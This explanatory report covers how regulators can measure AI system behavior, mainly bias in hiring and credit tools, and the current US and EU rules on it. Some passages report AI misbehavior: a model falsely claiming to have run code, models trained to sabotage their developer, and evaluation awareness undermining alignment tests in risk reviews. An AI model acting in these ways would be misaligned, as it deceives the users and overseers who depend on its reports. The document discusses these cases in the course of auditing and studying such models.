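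If the trigger is unknown, a regulator with access to the weights can try a method from Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*. They fine-tune a copy of the model on obvious examples of the suspected behavior but let only a small fraction of the weights change. A model that already has the behavior somewhere should need less change to show it everywhere. They measure

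R = (behavior score after training a fraction of the weights) / (score after training all of them)

In one test, Kane and colleagues used Qwen3.6-35B, which sometimes claims to have run code that it never ran, a behavior nobody had implanted. When they trained 5 percent of an adapter's weights, R was 0.64 for these false claims. It was zero for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, two behaviors that an extensive search had not found in the model. Safety training may make those two behaviors especially hard to teach, so the comparison could exaggerate the difference. The method does not reveal when a behavior occurs, and the researchers have not established its false positive or false negative rates.

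The regulator should also run the whole procedure on models known to be clean. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) had a person and an AI agent audit five models together. The pair identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of the two benign ones. Two clean models are too few to establish a low rate of false alarms, since a procedure that wrongly flagged 78 percent of clean models would still pass both about 5 percent of the time.

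If the matched applications and the lending records show no difference, the claim about cash pay remains unconfirmed. The test could have missed a narrow trigger, so the regulator may want to try other conditions, but it has no finding to act on.

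## What current rules require to be measured

Whether a regulator can demand evidence of a system's overall behavior, or act on it, depends on the law. In December 2026 the main rules in the United States and the European Union stand as follows:

| Rule | Status | Required measurement |
|---|---|---|
| New York City's Local Law 144 | Enforced since July 2023 | Selection or scoring rates and impact ratios, every year |
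| Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189 | Starts January 1, 2027 | None |
| California's employment regulations | In force since October 2025 | None, but test results can count as evidence |
| EU AI Act, hiring software and other listed high-risk uses | Starts December 2, 2027 | Accuracy, robustness and bias |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | In force since August 2025 | Evaluations of the most capable models |
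| US order on political neutrality in federal purchasing | Issued July 2025 | No fixed test |

### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) bars employers from using an automated tool to screen people for a job or promotion in the city unless an independent auditor has examined the tool within the past year. The auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, such as Black women. *Null Compliance* (2024), an early study of the law, describes it as the first in the world to require companies to conduct and publish bias audits of commercial algorithms.

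If the tool gives scores, the auditor can use each group's scoring rate, the share of the group that scores above the whole sample's median. This rate may be a poor guide to who gets an interview. Suppose half of men and half of women score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1, but 12 percent of men and 8 percent of women score in the top tenth. An employer that interviews only the top tenth selects women at two-thirds the rate of men.

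The reference population is normally the people the employer has already assessed with the tool. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the official guidance, also lets auditors combine records from several employers, even if they hired for different kinds of jobs. An employer can rely on a combined audit if it contributed its own records or is using the tool for the first time.

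This allows the pooling that hid disparities in the pymetrics records. Suppose other employers contribute 10,000 White and 10,000 Black applicants, and the tool selects 50 percent of the White applicants and 46 percent of the Black applicants. A small employer adds 100 applicants from each group, and the tool selects 50 of the White applicants and 25 of the Black applicants. The small employer's own impact ratio is 0.5, but it can rely on the pooled audit, where the ratio is 0.92.

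The guidance leaves other gaps. An auditor may omit any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data. In a pool of 50,000 applicants, that could be a group of 999 people, easily enough to detect a large disparity. Auditors are not allowed to infer missing race or sex from names or other information, and only have to report how many people are in an unknown category. In the pymetrics records, race would have been unknown for about 60 percent of applicants. When there are too few records, an auditor can use test data, for which the city sets no standards.

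Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the number of applicants, the rates and the impact ratios for each group. A bad result has no automatic consequence under the law, so an employer whose tool has an impact ratio of 0.5 can keep using it after publishing the figure and giving candidates the required notice. The result could still lead to a claim under other discrimination laws. Local Law 144 fines employers for using a tool without an audit or notice. Langley (2026) reports in *NYC Local Law 144* that these fines start at $500 for a first violation.

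The auditor must not work for the employer or the vendor, or have a financial interest in either, but the vendor can arrange the audit. The city does not approve or license auditors. Farley and Lansang (2025) argue in *AI Auditing* that audits need established standards and government oversight of the auditors, as in financial auditing. Under the city's current rules, two competent auditors could reach different results for the same tool by choosing different data.

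### How well the city enforces the law

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who reviews public agencies, published an audit of New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144, its AI hiring law. The auditors found enforcement "ineffective," and three-quarters of their test calls about the law went to the wrong place, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the city received only two complaints in two years. Among 32 companies, the auditors found 17 instances of possible noncompliance, while the city had found one. The city agency has since agreed to most of the audit's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

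Complaints are a poor way to enforce this kind of rule because a rejected applicant cannot see the selection rates. If the employer has ignored the law, she may not even know that it used a tool.

Employers also decide for themselves whether the law covers them. It applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgment. Consumer Reports' *New Research* explains that the city's definition covers a tool whose output is the only factor in a decision, the most important factor, or one that overrides other conclusions. An employer can therefore skip the audit by saying that its recruiters give the tool's score less weight than a résumé.

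*Null Compliance* examined 391 employers and found audit reports from 18. The researchers could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because some may not have used a tool the law covered. The published ratios are also a poor sample of the tools in use, because an employer with a bad result has a reason to conclude that the law doesn't apply.

### Colorado, California and Illinois

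Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have required companies to take care to prevent algorithmic discrimination and to assess the impact of their systems, but it never took effect. A federal court blocked its enforcement on April 27, 2026 (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026), and the governor signed a replacement on May 14. The law firm Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the replacement to concerns about overregulation and notes that the new law drops the impact assessments. The new law also drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026).

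The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), applies to decisions made from January 1, 2027, in areas such as employment, lending, housing and insurance. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warns that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay the new law. Under it, a company must tell people when an automated tool will materially influence a decision about them. If the outcome is bad for someone, the company has 30 days to explain in plain language what part the tool played. The person can correct inaccurate data and, where commercially reasonable, ask for a human review.

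These rights could help a declined borrower find an error in her own file, but nobody has to calculate a decline rate or compare groups. Companies must keep records for three years to show that they complied. The law suggests keeping version numbers and change logs, which could help an auditor match decisions to versions of a model. It does not specifically require companies to record outcomes by group.

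Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce the new duties, usually after giving the company 60 days to correct a violation. The Electronic Privacy Information Center objects in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* that many likely users of these tools are exempt and that individuals cannot sue over violations. Individuals can still sue under the state's older discrimination laws. The court then divides fault between the developer and the company that used the tool, and neither can use a contract to shift liability for its own discrimination to the other. An audit of outcomes could therefore matter in court even though the new law doesn't require one.

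California's employment regulations give employers a stronger reason to test for bias. They apply the state's existing discrimination law to automated tools and require employers to keep the tools' data for four years. They do not require bias tests, but a court can consider whether an employer ran them, how recent and thorough they were, and how the employer responded to the results. An employer that never tested, or that found a large disparity and ignored it, may have a weaker defense.

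From January 2027, separate California privacy regulations will require many businesses to tell people about automated technology used for significant decisions and, with some exceptions, to let them opt out. PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* reported in July 2026 that state lawmakers were also advancing bills that would require testing. Since January 2026, Illinois has banned discriminatory uses of AI in employment and required employers to give notice, according to Cunningham and Witt (2026). Like Colorado's new law, the Illinois law does not require employers to report a specific statistic.

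### The EU AI Act

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, sets December 2, 2027, as the start date for duties on the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III. That list includes recruitment and employee evaluation, as itcko's *EU AI Omnibus* notes. Some news reports say the duties for hiring software began in August 2026, probably because the original date was August 2, 2026, and other parts of the Act did begin to apply then. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the date is now August 2, 2028.

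Once the duties apply, a developer must test a high-risk system before selling it, using measures and thresholds chosen in advance. The developer must check its data for bias, state the system's accuracy in the instructions and, where appropriate, report how well the system performs for particular groups. The test data should represent the people the system will be used on. Developers must also monitor their systems after sale. The amendment kept this duty, according to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*.

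The Act does not set a maximum gap between groups or require an impact ratio. The EU intended technical standards to make the duties more precise, and cited delays in preparing them as one reason for the postponement. Until the standards exist, two developers could test the same hiring tool against different thresholds and both argue that they complied.

Developers of hiring software assess their own compliance. Regulators can demand the documentation, and national bodies that enforce discrimination law can obtain it through those regulators, but the public will see little of it. If a system fails to comply, regulators can order the company to correct or withdraw it. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher, with lower limits for smaller companies.

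Many existing tools may be exempt from these duties for years. A vendor that first sells a tool in November 2027 can keep selling it without complying until the vendor significantly changes the tool's design. The vendor would have to judge whether replacing the underlying language model counts as such a change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design has not changed.

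The amendment makes it easier for companies to use data on race, health and other sensitive characteristics to detect bias. They may do so only when strictly necessary, and only if other data, such as artificial or anonymized records, would not work. They may not pass the sensitive data to other parties and must delete it once they have corrected the bias or no longer need to keep it. These safeguards protect applicants, but they could make it hard for an outside auditor to repeat the company's analysis. The company might have to give the auditor tables of totals by group instead. Zaccour and colleagues found tables covering several thousand people dependable.

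The duties for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have applied since August 2, 2025 (Eduverse, *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*). All developers of these models must document them, with some exceptions for open models. Developers of the most capable models must also evaluate them using current, standardized methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke harmful behavior. These developers must assess and reduce large-scale risks and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The Office can demand the test results and has been able to seek fines since August 2026.

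These evaluations mainly concern what a model can do and how badly it might behave, so they need not measure how often a behavior occurs in ordinary use. A voluntary code of practice tells developers to consider four risks: chemical, biological and similar weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation. A developer could complete all these evaluations without learning whether employers' use of its model disadvantages older applicants.

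### Federal policy on disparate impact

While the EU is adding duties to look for bias, the US federal government is pulling back from claims based on unequal outcomes, known as disparate-impact claims. An executive order of April 2025 directed agencies to give these cases low priority. That September, the EEOC told its staff to close pending complaints that relied only on disparate impact. The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion of June 2026 would make future cases harder to win. But Congress wrote disparate-impact liability into Title VII in 1991, and neither an order nor an opinion can repeal it, so private plaintiffs can still bring these claims.

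Opponents of disparate-impact liability argue that it pressures employers to make decisions by race. An employer that fears a lawsuit over its selection rates may adjust its decisions until the rates look equal, which is itself discrimination. New Haven, for example, discarded a firefighters' promotion exam because few Black candidates had scored well enough, and the Supreme Court ruled against the city in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). Opponents also point out that rates can differ because applicants' qualifications differ, and that even a blameless employer has to pay for its defense.

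Supporters reply that an employer with unequal rates can still win a case by showing that its practice is job-related. They also argue that intent is often impossible to prove. In *Griggs*, the Supreme Court could strike down the diploma requirement without deciding why the company had adopted it. This argument is stronger for a machine-learning model, which may penalize a group through a variable that nobody chose for that purpose.

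Much of the disagreement depends on what employers can do about a disparity. They can sometimes reduce it by removing a variable that adds little accuracy, or by choosing another model that works just as well, and then apply the same rule to everyone. The opponents' objection would be very strong if employers could reduce the disparity only by treating applicants differently by race. Employers need to measure outcomes by group to find out how often they can avoid doing that.

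The change in policy makes matched-application tests more important to federal enforcement, because they can detect disparate treatment, which federal policy still opposes. These tests can support complaints from any group. Most of the newer models that Gao and colleagues tested slightly favored Black or female names, so a White or male applicant might cite similar results in a complaint.

### Political neutrality in federal purchasing

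Another executive order, issued in July 2025, requires language models that federal agencies buy to be truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. Developers should not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. In December 2025, the White House budget office issued guidance telling agencies to put these principles into contracts and to collect documentation from vendors, which can include the methods and results of their bias tests.

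Neither the order nor the guidance sets a common list of prompts, a grader or a maximum rate of biased replies. Vendors can choose their own tests, so a vendor could report a good score on Anthropic's measure of political slant and leave out a bad one on OpenAI's. Agencies see the results, but vendors do not have to publish them. If a model fails to comply, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor the cost of shutting the system down.

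The word "intentionally" also makes the requirement hard to test. A behavior rate can show that a model writes better essays for one party, but not whether its developer meant it to. An agency would need evidence of intent, such as the system prompt or the instructions given to the people who rated replies during training. A model could also lean strongly to one side by accident and arguably still comply.

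### The Workday case

The main court case testing statistical evidence about an AI vendor is *Mobley v. Workday*, in federal court in California. Derek Mobley, a Black man in his 40s who has a disability, sued Workday in February 2023, alleging that its screening software discriminates by race, age and disability. Workday says the case lacks merit, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2025).

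Employment discrimination law mainly covers employers, and Workday only sells them software. The court still let the case continue on the theory that Workday acted as its customers' agent. Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* explains that the judge found it plausible that employers had handed Workday their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates. The EEOC filed a brief supporting this theory, according to Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). The ruling would make vendors much more accountable than New York City's law does, since the city holds only employers responsible for an audit.

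In May 2025 the court gave preliminary approval for a nationwide collective action, which lets other applicants aged 40 and over join the age claim. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) reports that the court found Mobley had sufficiently alleged a "unified policy" of using Workday's recommendations to score, sort, rank or screen people. Applicants had until March 7, 2026, to join, according to Ho (2026). According to Akin's *District Court Grants Preliminary Certification of Collective Action*, Workday can ask the court to reconsider after the two sides exchange evidence.

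Whether there is a unified policy affects which statistics make sense. The plaintiffs can reasonably combine records from many employers if Workday's software treats applicants in much the same way for every customer. But if each employer's settings and job requirements largely determine who gets through, a combined selection rate could mislead in the same way as pooling different jobs.

Workday told the court that its software had been used to reject 1.1 billion applications during the period at issue. With that many records, statistical significance would be easy to show, so the dispute is likely to concern the size and cause of any gap between older and younger applicants. Employers often don't record age, so analysts may have to estimate it from graduation dates. Even if the plaintiffs prove a disparity, a defendant in an age discrimination case can argue that it resulted from a reasonable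 factor other than age, which is easier to show than the business necessity that Title VII requires in race and sex cases.

The court has not yet decided any of this. Bussing's *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* concludes from the text of a March 6, 2026, order that the order changed little. Workday then asked the judge to dismiss parts of the third amended complaint. She granted some of the request but denied most of it, according to the law firm Duane Morris. Workday had argued that California law does not cover its screening of people outside California for jobs that are also outside it. People of Color in Tech's *California Judge Allows Discrimination Claims To Proceed* (2026) reports that the judge let claims proceed over conduct at Workday's California headquarters. The disability claims also survived, according to GPA's *[US] Judge denies Workday’s application to dismiss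 hiring bias allegations* (2026).

These June 2026 rulings decide only whether the plaintiffs would have a valid claim if their allegations were true. They give vendors a reason to measure their tools' outcomes, but they are not evidence that Workday's software discriminates.

### Interpretability evidence and self-reports

Where these rules require measurement, they require outcome statistics, as in New York City, or testing, as in the EU. None requires interpretability evidence or a model's own report of its policy. An auditor can produce everything New York City requires from decision records alone.

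Some rules would allow a regulator to obtain more. The 2026 amendment to the EU AI Act lets the AI Office order companies to provide access to their systems and explain them. This power covers systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and AI within very large online platforms and search engines. The AI Office can also appoint independent auditors. It could presumably ask for the access needed to test a steering vector, though the text does not mention such methods. By contrast, the US order on political neutrality tells agencies to avoid requiring vendors to disclose model weights where practicable.

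Colorado's law comes closest to requiring companies to measure what a model gives weight to. A person who reviews a decision must have enough information to understand the "principal factors" behind the tool's output, though the company need not disclose the model's weights. The law does not specify how the company should identify those factors. Asking the tool would be easiest if it is a language model, but Plunkett and colleagues found that models' reports of how they weigh factors were only partly accurate without training.

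## Matching the evidence to a regulator's task

Current rules mostly leave regulators and companies to choose their own evidence. The best choice depends on whether the regulator is approving a system before use, monitoring it, investigating a complaint or checking that a remedy worked.

Before approval there are no real decisions to count, so the regulator has to predict the system's behavior from tests and simulations. The regulator can presume that the system does not comply until the company shows otherwise.

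Regulators monitor a system to detect changes, so the measurements must be inexpensive enough to repeat and must use the same definitions and grader each time. A regulator who runs a significance test every week at the 5 percent level should expect two or three false alarms a year from a system that hasn't changed. After one significant weekly result, the regulator should usually collect a larger sample before opening a case.

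A complaint concerns particular decisions, such as hiring decisions for one job in one spring. The regulator needs the version of the model that made those decisions, and often has to find the cause of a disparity as well as its size.

To confirm that a remedy worked, the regulator has to show that the disparity is now small, which takes more data than failing to find one. Some of the test cases should be new to the company, because a fix can work well on the cases its designers used but poorly on others.

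| Evidence | Question it answers | Access needed | Main error | Tasks it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rates from test prompts | How often does the model show a behavior on chosen prompts? | Black-box | Unrealistic prompts, evaluation awareness | Approval, remedies |
| Samples of real use | How often does the behavior occur in practice? | Usage records | Missing users, grading mistakes | Monitoring, remedies |
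| Deployment simulation | How often will a new model show the behavior? | Recent conversations and the new model | Differences between the simulation and the product | Approval |
| Decision records | Do outcomes differ between groups? | Decisions and group membership | Pooled jobs, missing group data | Monitoring, complaints, remedies |
| Matched applications | Does a signal of group membership change decisions? | Black-box | Other clues to group membership | Approval, complaints, remedies |
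| Edited activations | Do decisions depend on how the model represents a concept? | White-box | Internal states that no real input produces | Complaints |
| Labeled features of replies | How do models' replies differ? | Replies only | Behaviors that no feature picks up | Leads for approval and monitoring |
| Self-reports, with or without an adapter | What might be worth testing? | Black-box, or the weights for an adapter | Flattering or invented answers | Leads for any task |

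Adding a second kind of evidence with a different weakness often helps more than collecting a larger sample of the same kind, because more data will not correct most of these errors.

### Summaries aimed at a conflict of interest

Nobody can describe a complex model in full, so a regulator has to decide which parts of the model's behavior to examine. *Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) studies this choice as a game between a lender that builds a credit-scoring model and a regulator with partly different aims.

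The lender wants accurate predictions, so it chooses the model f with the lowest average squared error. The regulator also dislikes a gap in average scores between majority and minority applicants, and wants to minimize

E[(y − f(x))²] + λ(E[f(x) | majority] − E[f(x) | minority])

Here y is 1 if an applicant repays and 0 otherwise, f(x) is the predicted chance of repayment, and λ sets how much accuracy the regulator would give up to narrow the gap.

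The regulator sees only a summary of the model, a linear regression of its scores on a few variables, and can require certain coefficients in that regression. The lender's best response is to match those coefficients and otherwise keep the model it prefers, so the regulator controls only what the summary covers.

An obvious choice is to summarize the model with the variables that account for most of the variation in its scores. This gives the best description of average behavior, but Blattner and colleagues prove that it is generally not the best choice for the regulator. The lender's preferred score for an applicant differs from the regulator's by

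λ / (2m(1 − m)) × (m(x) − m)

where m is the majority's share of all applicants and m(x) is its share of applicants with characteristics x. The two sides therefore disagree most about applicants whose characteristics strongly predict their group. The best summary uses the variables that predict group membership, even if those variables have little effect on most scores.

Suppose a hiring model adds 20 points to an applicant's score for a degree and subtracts 15 for a gap in the résumé. Equal numbers of men and women apply. Half of each group has a degree, but 30 percent of women and 10 percent of men have a résumé gap. If degrees and gaps are unrelated, degrees account for about 74 percent of the variation in scores, so a one-variable summary of average behavior would include only the weight on degrees. But women score 3 points lower than men on average, entirely because of résumé gaps. A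 regulator who saw the weight on gaps could ask the employer to reduce it.

Blattner and colleagues tested the idea on about 300,000 credit files from people who opened a credit card in 2012. Their complex model used 518 variables, while the summaries and the simple model used five. They estimated race and ethnicity from names and addresses, and assumed that the lender approves anyone with a predicted repayment chance of at least 85 percent. The gaps are in percentage points:

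| Lender's model | Gap in approval rates | Gap in average scores | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex, unregulated | 4.5 | 10.1 | 0.0934 |
| Simple | 1.8 | 6.2 | 0.1103 |
| Complex, with a summary of average behavior | 0.9 | 4.6 | 0.1025 |
| Complex, with a summary aimed at the disparity | 0.0 | 4.0 | 0.1031 |

The targeted summary nearly eliminated the approval gap with little extra loss of accuracy. Its advantage was much smaller for average scores, which still differed by 4 points between the groups. The result for approvals may therefore depend on the 85 percent cutoff. A lender that also used the scores to set credit limits would still treat the groups differently.

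In a second test, the regulator worried about losses in a recession. The unregulated model approved 64.8 percent of the people who would default in one. That share fell to 64.0 percent with a summary of average behavior and to 63.5 percent with a targeted summary, so targeting helped only slightly.

Both regulated complex models had smaller gaps and errors than the lender's simple model. According to the theory, regulators should require a simple, fully transparent model only when their disagreement with the lender is harder to summarize than their own ideal model.

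The theory assumes that the summary is accurate and that the regulator knows where its interests conflict with the lender's. A summary designed to show racial disparities could easily leave out excessive risk-taking. An average behavior rate can also fail to show the behavior that concerns the regulator, as with OpenAI's estimate of political bias across all ChatGPT traffic.

### Testing a fixed model on a chosen population

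A regulator could skip the summary and judge companies by their results, for example by fining any employer whose selection rates differ too much between groups. Blattner and colleagues object in an earlier draft that results depend on circumstances as well as on the model. If one group's applicants happen to be less qualified this year, the gap can widen even if the model is acceptable. An employer that fears a fine might reject qualified applicants from another group to keep the rates close.

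In *Big Data and Discrimination* (2019), Spiess and the legal scholar Talia Gillis proposed a way to separate the model from its circumstances. Unlike a loan officer's decisions, which exist only after people apply, a lender's algorithm is a fixed rule before it has any customers. A regulator can therefore run that rule in advance on a population of its own choosing, and can use the same population for every lender. Gillis develops the case in *The Input Fallacy* (2022), which argues that regulators should look at outcomes because checking a model's inputs does not work. Other variables can stand in for race, so removing race from the data may leave the disparity almost unchanged.

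In the earlier example of two bank branches, the same model declined 16 percent of applicants in a retirement town and 31 percent beside a university. If the regulator tested both branches on a population with equal numbers of long and short credit histories, the model would decline 25 percent at each, so the regulator could see that the branches apply the same policy.

If the test population contains few people with short credit histories, the regulator will learn little about how the model treats them. The regulator can include enough people from each group that concerns it, and later compare the forecast with real decisions. It should also keep the test cases confidential and replace them regularly. For a language model, the company has to hold the instructions constant as well as the weights, and the model needs a new test if either later changes.

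### A review of software used by 40 employers

Suppose a vendor's language model screens applicants for 40 employers, and several women complain that it rejected them unfairly. Each employer had 400 male and 400 female applicants last year, all for one job. The regulator can obtain records from both the vendor and the employers.

Across all 40 employers, the model recommended 50 percent of men and 47 percent of women, an impact ratio of 0.94. Because pooling hid disparities in the pymetrics records, the regulator also tests each employer separately. At six of them, the model recommended 50 percent of men but only 36 percent of women, a ratio of 0.72. These gaps remain statistically significant after correcting for the 40 tests. At the other 34, the average gap is 1 percentage point, which could be due to chance, though a few of those employers may have disparities the tests missed.

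The regulator then checks whether the model responds to gender itself. It draws 1,000 real applications at random from the six employers and runs each one twice with the employer's instructions, once with a man's name and once with a woman's. The model recommends only the man's version in 30 pairs and only the woman's in 26. It therefore recommends the man's version 0.4 percentage points more often, with a 95 percent interval from about −1.1 to 1.9.

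The records therefore show a gap of 14 points, while the matched test shows almost none. Both results can be right, because the test changes only the name. But the tested model might also differ from the one that made the decisions. To check, the regulator reruns last year's applications with their original names. The model reproduces 98 percent of the recorded decisions, which is about how often two runs of the same model agree. The regulator can now look for a cause other than the name.

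The model might still infer gender from the rest of the application. The vendor built its product on an open model, so the regulator can obtain white-box access. The regulator removes the model's gender direction, which is the difference between its average activations for men and women, as Karvonen and Marks did, and reruns the applications. The gap falls only from 14 points to 13, and removing a second gender direction, computed from different texts, gives nearly the same result, so the model's representation of gender is probably not the main cause. If the edit had removed most of the gap, the regulator would have changed other clues to gender, such as membership in a women's sports club, to find out which inputs caused it.

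The regulator looks for possible causes by asking the model what it gives weight to. The model's answers list relevant skills, clear writing, recent experience and an unbroken work history. The regulator uses these answers only as leads. Unbroken work history looks promising, because 40 percent of women and 10 percent of men who applied to the six employers had taken a career break of at least a year.

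The regulator runs another 1,000 pairs that differ only in whether the applicant took a break. The model recommends only the applicant without a break in 420 pairs and only the applicant with one in 20, an effect of 40 points. Breaks are 30 percentage points more common among the women, so they would produce a gap of about

0.30 × 40 = 12 points

The remaining 2 points could be due to chance. The regulator also finds that the six employers had instructed the model to prefer continuous employment, while the other 34 had not.

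The regulator has now identified a specific practice that causes most of the disparity, and the employers can try to show that the job requires it. Even if none of the leads had revealed the cause, the disparity in the records would still be a valid finding.

The six employers agree to delete the instruction. On last year's applications, the revised system recommends 50 percent of men and 48 percent of women. Using the same applicants isolates the effect of the change. New applicants may differ, so the regulator also requires evidence that the gap among them is below 5 points. After three months, with 600 men and 600 women, the gap is 2 points. The range for an equivalence test is about −3 to 7 points, so the gap could still be too large. If the gap is still 2 points after a full year, with 2,400 men and 2,400 women, the range is about −0.4 to 4.4 points and the remedy passes. The regulator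 should also check for disparities by race and age, since deleting the instruction may have changed who gets recommended in other ways.

### Evidence supplied by the company

The regulator in this example drew its own samples and ran the model itself. When the company does both, it can get a favorable result by choosing convenient evidence, without falsifying anything. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported a claim of very low risk in February 2026. The claim rested mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic employees.

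To prevent selective evidence in a hiring audit, the regulator can ask for a list of every decision in the period and compare the total with the employers' own applicant counts. It can then choose the sample at random. Before anyone calculates results, the company should explain in writing which records it wants to exclude and why.

The regulator also has to know that the tested model is the one in use. A company can record a cryptographic hash of each version, a short code computed from the model's files that changes if anyone alters them. It can then log the hash with the instructions and settings for each decision. The hash does not prove that those files produced a particular decision, so it is still worth rerunning old applications. If two runs of the same version disagree with each other on 2 percent of applications, but a rerun disagrees with the company's records on 15 percent, the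 company should have to explain the difference.

The terms of an outside audit affect what the public learns. For example, pymetrics had no veto over the findings of Bommasani and colleagues. Suppose 20 vendors commission audits and five find adverse impact. If vendors can block publication, and four of those five do, only one of the 16 published audits will show a problem. That is about 6 percent, compared with 25 percent of all the audits. A regulator reading an audit should know who chose and paid the auditor, whether the company could block or edit the report, and whether the auditor could disclose that something was missing.

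### METR's reviews of Anthropic

The terms of outside evaluations can vary a lot, as METR's work with Anthropic in 2026 shows. For its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. It also had access to the model for 10 business days and ran a few tests of its own. METR received no payment, and Anthropic could edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

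In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on catastrophic risks, including misalignment. It argued that the risk from misalignment was low because its models were unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, the misalignment it knew about would cause little expected harm, and severe misalignment throughout a model's behavior was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It also argued that safeguards would probably limit much of the remaining harm.

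In October, METR reviewed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers described their work as relatively lightweight and used only the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments.

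METR's best guess was that the risk had indeed been low as of July 2026. Jurkovic and colleagues based this view mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

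A regulator who learned only that an outside reviewer agreed with Anthropic would misunderstand the result. Limited capabilities keep risk low only temporarily, so the conclusion may not hold for the next model. A reassuring report is also weak evidence if its methods often miss problems, as many interpretability tools do.

METR (2026) had raised a related concern in March about Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR's main disagreement was that evaluation awareness might weaken the alignment tests. For that review, METR saw the unredacted report, received answers to more than two dozen questions, and judged Anthropic's redactions against four criteria. That judgment helps readers who cannot see the redacted text.

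On October 15, Anthropic announced broader access for six METR staff members. They can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk team, and Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*).

In November, METR published two assessments that drew on extensive non-public data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster.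 METR could still publish its main conclusions and list the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

The greater access gave METR more evidence, but outsiders could not check much of its reasoning. This matters because METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that such evidence should be public because the field has no settled way to measure the risk of losing control of AI, and companies do not yet make standardized claims that an auditor could verify. The argument is weaker for hiring audits, where the impact ratio has a standard formula and an auditor can publish the counts behind it without revealing how the vendor's model works.
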